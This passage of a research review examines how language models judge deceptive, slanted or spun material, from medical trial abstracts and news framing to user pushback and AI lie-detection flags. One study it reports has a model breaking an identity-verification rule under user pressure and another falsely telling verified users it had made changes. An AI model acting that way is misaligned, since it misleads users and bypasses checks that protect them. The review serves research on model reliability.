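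Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Honest advice raised this to 91 per cent and malicious advice lowered it to about 31. With malicious advice, Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell the least, by 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell the most, by 48. Claude Opus 4.8's fell by 75 points in the website task but only 10 in the coding task. Being good at a task without advice did not reliably protect an agent from malicious advice.

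The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. In a further version, each agent rated the value of following the advice from −1 to 1 before acting. For every model, the average rating was above zero for honest advice and below zero for malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues used these ratings to build a "vigilance harness", which tracks how useful the adviser has been and weighs that against the agent's own ability. With the harness, agents given malicious advice performed about as well as they did without advice, and agents given honest advice kept most of its benefit.

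The experiment used only 24 tasks, four of them with websites, so the figures for particular models are rough. It also tested vigilance in a broader sense than the credit card experiment. The agents knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser, so they had to infer its motive from the quality of the advice.

### Users who push back

A source may also insist that a disputed account is correct. The manager might respond to a question about a gap in her report by saying that she is a chartered engineer and that the industry handbook supports her. She could be correcting the judge's mistake or covering up her own, and a good judge should accept her answer only in the first case.

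Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how well seven models distinguish correction from manipulation. Each model answered questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. A simulated user then pressed it to change its answer, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes the reverse, using the same kinds of pressure. The researchers calculated d-prime, the measure of discriminability used for lie detection, from how often the model gave way when the user was right and how often it gave way when the user was wrong.

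| Models | Gave way to a wrong user | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too extreme to estimate |

The GPT-6 models did much better than the rest. Stronger wording made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way, and it reliably swayed only Ministral 14B. Compared with simply disagreeing, citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way, including both GPT-6 models. It also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the titles could use them to help judge whether the user was right.

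How readily a model gave way in an argument did not predict whether it would break a rule under pressure. The same models played customer-support agents, who could change a user's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed an identity check. Five of the seven never broke the rule, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the arguments. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Under pressure, models seem to hold to a rule tied to something they can check better than they hold to an opinion. Ministral 8B had a different fault and falsely told a fifth of verified users that it had made changes.

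Basta and colleagues also instructed three models to change an answer only if a fresh check supported the change. When users claimed authority, this cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut its corrections when users were right from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna gave way less to both kinds of user without becoming better at telling them apart. Instructing a model to be wary can easily make it resist valid corrections too.

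### A charitable view of motives

To discount a selfish source, a reader first has to consider that the source might be selfish. Two related papers suggest that models are slower to do so than people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. He either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. (This is Xiaoyan Wu, not the Addison Wu of the sponsorship experiment.)

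GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rated, on six-point scales, the motives and character of a doctor deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud. The researchers compared the results with two published samples of 125 and 742 people. Models and people largely agreed on which choices showed good character but attributed those choices to different motives. On average, the models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.70 points higher. They rated his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. In the smaller sample, people saw more hostility in a doctor who reported the fraud than in one who kept quiet, while the models' ratings showed little consistent difference.

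*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 4 12B and in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Gemma rated a doctor who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, including duty, so the pattern was not indiscriminate kindness.

A charitable rating could mean that a model represents malice internally but has learned not to report it. Wu and Shi checked this in Gemma with linear probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents an idea. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 0 matched texts that stated the opposite motive and 1 matched texts that stated the motive. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the hospital, intent to harm scored 0.10 on the probes and −0.02 in the rating, a difference that could be due to chance.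 Duty scored 0.69 on the probes but 1.18 in the rating. Gemma therefore seems not to have represented an intent to harm that it left out of its rating, but it did rate duty higher than it represented it internally.

In another test, people and Gemma explained in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers, or had stayed silent. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55 and 93 per cent of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. When they added an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, the share was 7 per cent or less.

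These results do not show that the models are too charitable. The people may have been too cynical, and the characters are fictional, so they have no true motives that could settle the question. Both papers also use the same doctor's story and share a first author. A whistleblower is a more sympathetic figure than a manager protecting her bonus, and nobody has run the same comparison on people who withhold information to protect themselves.

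The grudge result fits the earlier experiments, in which models used a motive stated in the prompt but made little use of one they had to infer. An inspector could therefore tell the model how the manager's bonus depends on the plant's safety record. But every manager with the same bonus terms has the same incentive, so the model would have equal reason to discount reports from managers with nothing to hide.

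## Noticing slant and still being influenced by it

An inspector might ask a model whether "an 83 per cent pass rate" is a flattering way to describe two failures among twelve safety valves, and the model might correctly answer yes. He might then ask how safe the plant is. If the model rates the plant safer than it would have after reading "two of the twelve valves failed", the flattering phrase has influenced the rating even though the model can recognise it. The best material for testing this comes from medicine, where researchers have studied spin in trial reports for years.

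### Spin in medical trials

In a clinical trial, researchers normally choose a primary outcome in advance, such as how long patients live, and judge the treatment mainly by that. If the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, chance could plausibly explain it. Researchers can then make the treatment look better by emphasising a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients who did well.

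In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and her co-authors examined 72 trials whose primary outcomes were not significant. They found spin in the conclusions of 58 per cent of the abstracts and in 18 per cent of the titles. More recently, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Twenty of those trials used optimistic language about unfavourable results and only three selectively left out an outcome, so a careful reader could spot most of this spin in the text.

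Boutron and her colleagues then tested whether spin influences experts in a 2014 experiment. They collected 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin and wrote a neutral version of each. Each of 300 clinicians read one abstract and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference before rounding was 0.71 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians who read the spun versions also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some may have sensed that something was wrong, but as a group they still rated the treatment as more likely to benefit patients.

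### The same abstracts, read by 22 models

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several versions of Llama and seven models trained for biomedicine.

In the first task, the prompt defined spin and asked whether an abstract contained it. The models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 per cent and GPT-4o Mini 85 per cent, but some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. Biomedical training made no clear difference.

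A more detailed prompt may help. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories. In four passes over the cancer abstracts, the model identified every spun version and correctly classified 91 per cent of the neutral ones. It then flagged 45 per cent of 663 psychiatric abstracts. If its false-positive rate was the same for these, about 39 per cent contained spin.

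For the second task, Yun and colleagues asked the models the same questions that the clinicians had answered, without mentioning spin. The models could reply only with a number. The researchers then fitted a simple equation for each model:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × spin

Here "spin" is 1 for a spun abstract and 0 for a neutral one, so β₀ is the model's average rating of the neutral abstracts and β₁ is the number of points spin adds. On the question about benefit to patients, spin added 3.38 points on average, nearly five times its effect on clinicians. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians, including the six that had detected it with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

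In the third task, the models explained each abstract in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three of the better detectors then rated the treatment from these summaries alone. Summaries of spun abstracts scored higher than summaries of neutral ones, by 2.5 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.6 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.3 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The same raters had shown similar gaps on the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries.

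Models can also add a slant that the source lacks. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model and human summaries of 100 medical articles and found that the odds of a broad, generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models on news and found that their summaries often contained more framing than human ones. This tendency can't explain Yun and colleagues' gaps, though, because the models summarised both versions of each abstract.

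### One trial, two abstracts

One of the 30 pairs reports a trial of two drugs for advanced breast cancer, which the researchers called treatment A and comparator B so that readers would not recognise them. The primary outcome was the time before the disease progressed. This is how the two versions differ:

| | With spin | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | A was "as effective as" B (hazard ratio 0.92, p = 0.43) | A was "not more effective than" B (same figures) |
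| Median time to progression | 5.4 months with A, 3.4 with B | Same figures |
| Patients with a clinical benefit | 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B (p = 0.26) | Not given |
| Median time to treatment failure | Not given | 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B (p = 0.69) |
| Deaths | Not given | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective" and is an additional option for patients | A was "not more effective" |

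A hazard ratio of 0.92 means that the disease progressed at a rate about 8 per cent lower with A than with B. The confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.14, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 26 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher. If the drugs were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 43 per cent of such trials.

The trial therefore failed to show that A was better. "As effective as" presents the lack of a clear difference as proof that the drugs are equal. To support that claim, researchers normally decide in advance how much worse the new drug could be and still count as equivalent, then show that their data rule out anything worse. The abstract mentions no such limit. The spun conclusion also says that the results slightly favour A, but this relies partly on differences that could easily be due to chance.

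But the two abstracts differ in content as well as wording. Someone who reads the spun version learns that more patients benefited from A, while someone who reads the neutral version learns that slightly more patients on A died. Neither fact is strong evidence, but a reader with no other information could reasonably rate the two abstracts differently. The question is also ambiguous, because if B is a good drug, A could benefit patients without being any better than B.

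The clinicians' ratings partly address this objection. The clinicians read the same pairs and answered the same question, so any difference that the facts justified should have affected their ratings too. Their ratings shifted by 0.71 points. Even if that whole shift was justified, the average model's ratings shifted 2.67 points too far. But the clinicians may have reacted too little, since they rated both versions low and probably knew how often abstracts overstate results.

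Comparing the models with experts also sets a high bar. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, which Boutron also led, spin in news stories about new drugs raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of the treatments by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The material was different, so the comparison is rough, but the models' average of 3.38 looks more like an exaggerated lay response than an expert one.

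### Telling a model what it has noticed

The first two tasks were separate conversations, so a model rating a treatment had not been asked about spin and may not have checked for it. Yun and colleagues tried three ways to bring it up: they gave the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier answer to that question, or asked it to detect spin and then rate the treatment in a single answer.

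They repeated the experiments on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Reviewers had already identified spin in these abstracts, and GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The table shows how many points spin added to the benefit rating, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
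| Correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect, then interpret | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |
| Clinicians, for comparison | 0.71 | Not tested |

The correct label removed a little under half of the effect in both sets. The models' own labels helped less with the cancer trials and not at all with the others, where the models detected spin with only 60 per cent accuracy. A wrong label can do harm, because a model that misses the spin is then told that the abstract has none.

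Spin had a smaller effect in the second set even without a remedy. GPT-4o may have left some spin in its neutral versions, which would reduce the effect and make the two versions in each pair harder to tell apart. Without human ratings of these pairs, we can't tell how large the effect should have been.

On the cancer trials, having the models detect spin before interpreting the results worked better than giving them the correct label. Yun and colleagues had hoped that answering in two steps would make the models think more critically. But on the larger set, the correct label worked best, so the advantage of the two-step approach may not be general.

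The prompts for all three remedies also told the models to treat an abstract with spin more sceptically. No prompt gave that instruction without a label or a detection step, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from noticing spin and how much from being told what to do about it.

A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a model that rated every treatment 2 out of 10 would have no gap. In one published example, GPT-4o Mini read about a trial that added a new technique to a standard examination for abnormal cells in the cervix. The spun abstract emphasised a subgroup in which the technique found more cases, while the neutral abstract reported no significant difference overall. The model rated the technique 7 with spin and 3 without. When it had to detect spin first, those ratings fell to 4 and 2. The rating for the spun abstract fell more,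 as it should have, but the model also became harsher about the neutral abstract, which had nothing wrong with it.

### Asking a narrower question

A reader asked whether a treatment would benefit patients has to decide which results matter, and spin influences that decision. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked only whether a trial had met its primary outcome. Of the 250 cancer trials they used, 104 had not. When OpenAI's o1 read only the conclusions, it mistook about 12 of these failures for successes. When it read the whole abstracts, it mistook about 3, and its overall accuracy was 97 per cent.

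Koechli and colleagues had not selected trials for spin, so their set was easier than Boutron's. Even so, o1 judged ten failed trials successful from the conclusion but unsuccessful from the abstract. Six of the conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed the primary outcome with better secondary ones. In the last two, o1 had confused the new treatment with the one used for comparison. A disagreement between the two readings can therefore be a sign of spin, but it can also result from the model's own error.

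Another narrow check is whether researchers reported the outcome they had planned to measure. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, had small open models compare planned and reported outcomes. For example, a reported outcome of "pain" does not fully match a plan to measure pain severity and knee movement. The majority vote of three models reached an F1 score of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs. Older models trained for this comparison had scored between 0.87 and 0.90, though on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

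A legal experiment also suggests that a clear question offers some protection. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation, and in others he had mocked the court. The difference was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done.

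GPT-4o was also one of the 22 models that spin influenced. The difference may be that it had precedent to show what to disregard, whereas nothing in the medical prompt instructed it to put the primary outcome first. Similarly, models pressed by insistent users gave up correct answers more readily than they broke a rule they could check. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, because some legal scholars think judges should sometimes depart from strict rules. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested models as jurors and found that 70 to 80 per cent of them did not change their decision after reading the defendant's statement.

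### Framing tests on newer models

Yun and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Several experiments from 2026 address related questions about news and scientific papers, mostly by changing the presentation while keeping the facts the same.

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can notice slant and still be influenced by it. Zhou and Zhang wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo 2.5 Pro, Dots 3 and LongCat 2.0) to rate how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. All four models rated emotional headlines as more misleading than plain ones, but they also rated events with emotional headlines as more severe, by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point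 scale. Positive headlines lowered the severity ratings by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

This matches the pattern from the medical abstracts, but the effect is smaller relative to the scale. It may also be partly reasonable, because a model with only a headline might treat alarming wording as weak evidence of a serious event. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones. When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article as well, the effect on severity fell by 54 to 80 per cent but did not disappear in any model. More text helps in science too. In some fields, one model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, according to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026).

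Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested five models as reviewers of 120 machine-learning papers. Other models had rewritten the papers to sound more or less impressive, with instructions to keep the methods and results unchanged. Emphasising favourable comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest reviewers tested, was fairly steady under the standard prompt, with its scores moving by less than 0.2 points on average across the six kinds of rewriting.

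Li and colleagues also told the reviewers to be strict. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to presentation. Similarly, an inspector who tells a model to be tough on every report may get lower ratings for all of them, with flattering reports still rated above plain ones.

No comparable test of models on company documents seems to exist. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) covers human analysts, who overreact to optimistic stories in earnings calls and underreact to signs of uncertainty.

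### Finding the slant and taking it out

To correct for slant, a reader has to know which passages it affects. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators marked passages in 50 news articles that could bias a reader, for instance by offering an expert's status in place of evidence. Six leading models came close to human agreement on which kinds of bias an article contained, but were much worse at locating the biased passages. The best model's F1 score was 0.22, compared with 0.50 between two annotators. The models tended to mark passages with an obvious cue, such as a quoted expert, even when the article gave evidence for the claim, so a model could correctly call a report slanted and still distrust the wrong passage.

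Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether models can remove slant they have identified. GLM-5.2 slanted 60 news articles without changing their facts, by choosing loaded words, changing who appeared as the subject of a sentence, or reordering the material. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each had to identify the slant and then, with its own diagnosis available, write a neutral version.

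The models identified both the type and direction of the slant in 19 per cent of cases. In those cases, they still reversed only 75 of the 1,052 slanting edits, or 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Reordered material was the hardest to correct. The score may be too harsh, because a model can't determine which paragraph came first without seeing the original article. But the models also left most of the loaded words and altered subjects in place, and longer reasoning made no consistent difference.

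A model that rates a treatment without considering spin, as in the medical experiment, may only need a reminder, but Liu's models had already identified the slant and still left most of it in. Users also can't safely rely on a model's own assessment of whether it has succeeded. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found that when models rewrote partisan headlines to appeal to readers on the other side, they overestimated how well the new versions worked.

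### Representing an intention without acting on it

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (July 2026) looked for the same kind of gap inside models. The experiment used messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence showed whether they wanted praise or criticism, and the final words were identical in both cases. Kwon trained a linear probe to read the sender's wish from the model's internal activity just before it replied. The probe was right every time in all six main models, even with phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

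The replies were less reliable. When the sender wanted praise, Qwen2.5-3B held back unrequested feedback only 65 per cent of the time. Two other models did about as badly, and the remaining three held it back 82 to 93 per cent of the time. When Kwon adjusted Qwen's internal activity along a direction associated with the wish for praise, its figure rose to 98 per cent. Qwen had information about the sender's wish that could change its reply, but it did not use that information consistently.

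The wish for praise is harmless and all six models were small, so the result does not show that a model represents an intention to mislead. Wu and Shi probed Gemma on the whistleblower stories and found little sign that it represented a hostile motive without using it in its ratings. Nobody has yet probed a model while it rates a spun abstract, so it is unclear whether the model represents the spin but fails to use it, or represents it only when asked about it.

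Kwon's attempts to fix the problem with instructions are more directly useful. Telling Qwen explicitly what the sender wanted raised the figure from 65 to 93 per cent, but a vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45 per cent, apparently because the model took it as encouragement to help. The prompts that worked in other studies were more specific. Wu and colleagues' reminder about sponsored videos named the speaker's intentions and incentives, and the prompt that most reduced the effect of spin on the cancer trials contained a definition of spin, a question about whether it was present and instructions for what to do if it was.

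## Using models to oversee people and institutions

When a model flags a report, an inspector can look up a fact, order a new test or accuse the manager of deception. An accusation requires much stronger evidence than looking up a fact does. How much a flag justifies depends on the model's accuracy, how common deception is, and how people behave after seeing the model's result.

### Tools in use and tools in testing

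Regulators used software to analyze company documents before today's language models existed. In a 2017 speech, Scott Bauguess, then acting chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said the agency's algorithms were five times better than random selection at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might merit a referral to enforcement staff. He added that many of the flags had innocent explanations, so expert staff had to examine them.

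In 2018, Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, a program that estimated from the text of a robbery complaint whether the complainant had invented the crime. They stopped using it in 2024. VeriPol was simpler than a language model, but it is an exception to the statement by Loconte and colleagues in December 2025 that computational methods of assessing credibility "are not yet applied in real-life situations". Officers typed up the complaints, so its estimates depended partly on how an officer had worded the complainant's account.

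Most systems built on language models are still at the research stage. Ma and colleagues have released Eva-4B, a classifier for evasive answers on earnings calls, and suggest that its labels could be used to alert investors. They think their approach might also work on political interviews and legal depositions, but have not tested it there. Studies of spin in clinical trial reports have run experiments on published abstracts, and studies of courtroom testimony have used old recordings. Developers of AI scribes do routinely use one model to check another's clinical notes, but this is oversight of software rather than of people who may be hiding something.

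The Israeli newsroom Shomrim has built a beta version of a tool that analyzes Hebrew articles. JournalismAI's *Shomrim's AI tool flags subtle news distortions* describes a set of language-model agents that each look for one of more than 30 patterns. Some patterns concern missing information, such as who was involved or where a claim came from. Others concern loaded wording, anonymous sources and headlines the article does not support. The tool does not check whether the reported facts are true.

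Shomrim's team tried it on an article they had written about nuclear talks between the United States and Iran. It flagged a reference to "voices from both sides" because the article never said whose voices they were. It also flagged the first mention of the American envoy Steve Witkoff because it left out his first name and title, though few readers would call that a distortion. When the team showed colleagues the results for an article from a respected newspaper, an argument began over the flag on the headline, and two colleagues said they had read the article and thought it was solid.

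The team gives no error rates, and even a low rate adds up across so many patterns. If each of 30 checks wrongly flagged 3 per cent of sound articles, and the errors were independent, about 60 per cent of them would get at least one flag. An editor can dismiss a wrong flag in seconds, but the team also plans to compute a quality score for each article, and a reader who sees only the score can't discount the wrong flags behind it.

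### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged statement really is deceptive depends on the base rate (b), the share of deceptive statements the model catches (H) and the share of honest ones it flags (F):

P(deceptive | flagged) = bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)F)

The headline results of Markowitz and Levine's 2026 experiment imply that models catch about 46 per cent of lies and flag about 37 per cent of honest statements. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 statements, of which 5 per cent are deceptive. The models would catch 230 of the 500 deceptive statements and flag 3,515 of the 9,500 honest ones. Only 230 of the 3,745 flagged statements, or 6 per cent, would be deceptive, compared with 5 per cent of all statements. Of the statements the models passed, 4 per cent would still be deceptive, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from whether a statement was flagged or passed.

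Giving the models a different theory of deception would not help much. At the same base rate, the published results for the seven theories imply that between 4.8 and 7.0 per cent of flags would be correct. Under two of the theories, a flagged statement would be slightly less likely to be deceptive than one picked at random.

Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem either. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of deception by H ÷ F, about 1.24 here, so the regulator would need about 14 of them to get from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. Fourteen runs of similar models on the same text would not be independent, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the others.

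Fox and colleagues' pipeline for finding omissions in clinical notes does much better because it compares each note with a full record. The table shows how often a flag would be right at three assumed base rates.

| Method | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Right at 1% | Right at 5% | Right at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging lies from wording | 46% | 37% | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| Omission pipeline, benchmark notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 8% | 32% | 69% |
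| Omission pipeline, real notes | 52% | 22% | 2% | 11% | 37% |

The benchmark row is based on only three false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 7 per cent and the base rate were 5 per cent, only 16 per cent of flags would be correct. The row for real notes may be too pessimistic, because the human audit may have missed some omissions.

Flags like these are poor grounds for an accusation, but they can be useful for deciding what to check. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 reports have an important omission and the regulator's staff have time to examine 200. They should expect to find 10 omissions if they choose reports at random. If they choose from those the pipeline flags, they should find about 65 at its benchmark rates, or about 22 at its rates for real notes. Of every 200 statements flagged by a model that judges wording alone, about 12 would be deceptive.

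The best argument for screening at scale is that nobody is going to read all 10,000 reports closely, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect model is often no check at all. However, at its benchmark rates the pipeline would miss 377 of the 500 omissions, so a company could not fairly cite the absence of a flag as proof that its report was complete.

Markowitz and Levine warn that deception detection with AI is "not ready for primetime in a forensic or applied sense", but they see one possible use at scale. Models that could search the theories' publications called slightly fewer statements truthful, and Markowitz and Levine suggest that a fact-checking system covering millions of headlines might benefit from this lower bias towards presuming honesty. However, these models were no more accurate, so such a system would flag more statements without making each flag more reliable.

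The warning and the argument for screening are fairly easy to reconcile, because an inspector can check some flags and not others. He can settle a flag from the omission pipeline in a minute by looking up the missing fact in the log. When a model calls a statement deceptive because of its wording, he has nothing to look up, so the flag stays attached to the person without being confirmed or dismissed.

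### Who gets flagged by mistake

In the example with 10,000 statements, the model flags 3,515 honest statements as suspicious. These mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across speakers. Eva-4B's most common mistake was to rate a direct answer as less direct than it was, usually because of a hedge, and some people hedge more than others. Some do it because they are careful, some because their job or upbringing taught them to be polite, and some because they are working in a foreign language and aren't sure of the exact word.

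People already make this sort of mistake. *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers* (Da Silva and Leach, 2013) found that observers tended to believe native English speakers but disbelieve second-language speakers. *Culture Moderates Changes in Linguistic Self-Presentation and Detail Provision When Deceiving Others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) compared four ethnic groups and found that lying could change people's wording in opposite directions, for instance in how often they referred to themselves. A rule learned from one group can therefore misjudge people from another. The Hong Kong participants who did not regard leaving out information as deceptive would presumably also leave different things out of their reports.

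Nobody seems to have measured how often current models repeat these errors when they look for evasion or omission. If second-language speakers were a tenth of a workforce and a model wrongly flagged them three times as often as their colleagues, they would account for a quarter of all false alarms.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An honest manager who files twelve monthly reports, each with a 2.7 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 28 per cent chance of at least one flag in the year if the errors are independent. If her writing style causes the errors, the model may flag her every month while never flagging a colleague, and a supervisor who sees repeated flags will probably take them as confirmation that she is withholding something.

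Before using a tool, a regulator could test whether it flags honest statements from some groups more often than from others. She would need statements already known to be honest from each group the tool will judge, and would have to compare the rates by group because an overall accuracy figure would not show the difference.

### What people do with a machine's verdict

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. For lie detection, the evidence that this helps is poor.

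Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. Half of the statements contained lies embedded in an account of a real kind of event, which makes them more like the plant manager's report than invented hotel reviews are. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly deceptive) to 50 (certainly truthful), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers generated the detector's verdicts from the correct answers, so that it was right 54 per cent of the time for one group and 89 per cent for the other.

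Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the detector's when it rated a statement deceptive, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it rated one truthful. The higher the detector's confidence in a deceptive rating, the further participants departed from it. Participants who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its ratings in general.

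The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because someone who ignored the detector and always answered near the middle would also end up further from its extreme verdicts than from its mild ones. The finding that the effect of confidence depended on the detector's accuracy disappeared when the researchers put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

The loss of accuracy is harder to explain away. The better detector alone would rank a truthful statement above a deceptive one 90 per cent of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts did so only 76 per cent of the time. Those who saw the weaker detector's verdicts scored 57 per cent, which was not significantly better than that detector's own 54. Kleinberg and Verschuere found something similar in 2021 with a real classifier, whose accuracy fell from 69 per cent to chance level when people could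 adjust or overrule it.

These participants were wrong to reject so many accusations only because half of the statements were deceptive. Where 5 per cent of statements are deceptive, a detector that is right 89 per cent of the time would be right in only about 30 per cent of its accusations, and it would be sensible to doubt most of them. The participants knew that the statements included both truths and lies but not in what proportion, so they may have assumed that most were honest, as they would in everyday life. They also had nothing at stake, and nobody told them what would happen to a person they accused.

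An earlier experiment found the opposite risk. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk and her co-authors had one group judge statements without help, showed a second group an algorithm's verdict every time, and let a third choose whether to see it. According to Loconte and colleagues, people were reluctant to accuse anyone without the algorithm's support. Those who chose to see the verdict were more likely to go along with an accusation than those who saw it automatically.

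Some of that difference may arise because people who request a verdict are already suspicious, so an accusation confirms what they thought. But most real overseers will have requested the verdict. An inspector who runs a report through a detector because something about the manager bothers him is in the same position as the people who were most ready to follow an accusation, and he can tell himself that the accusation came from the machine.

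Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which found that combining people with AI tends to help in tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where they are worse. People are bad at judging lies from wording, but they can easily look up a detail, such as a valve, in a log. Human review should therefore work better for flagged omissions than for accusations of lying, although nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

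### A risk report and its private version

Companies that develop AI now publish reports on the dangers of their own models, which puts them in much the same position as the plant manager. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company did not yet believe that the assistance had doubled the pace of the work.

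METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, the company said that research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

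METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was accurate if the factor was 1.97. A reader could still take it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and had no way of knowing that the company thought more than two was plausible. That fits the definition of a half-truth if readers did draw the wrong conclusion. Whether it was a strategic omission depends on the company's purpose, which the documents don't show. The company believed its estimate erred on the high side, so "not yet" may have been its sincere best judgement, and a public summary always leaves out some of the uncertainty in a longer document.

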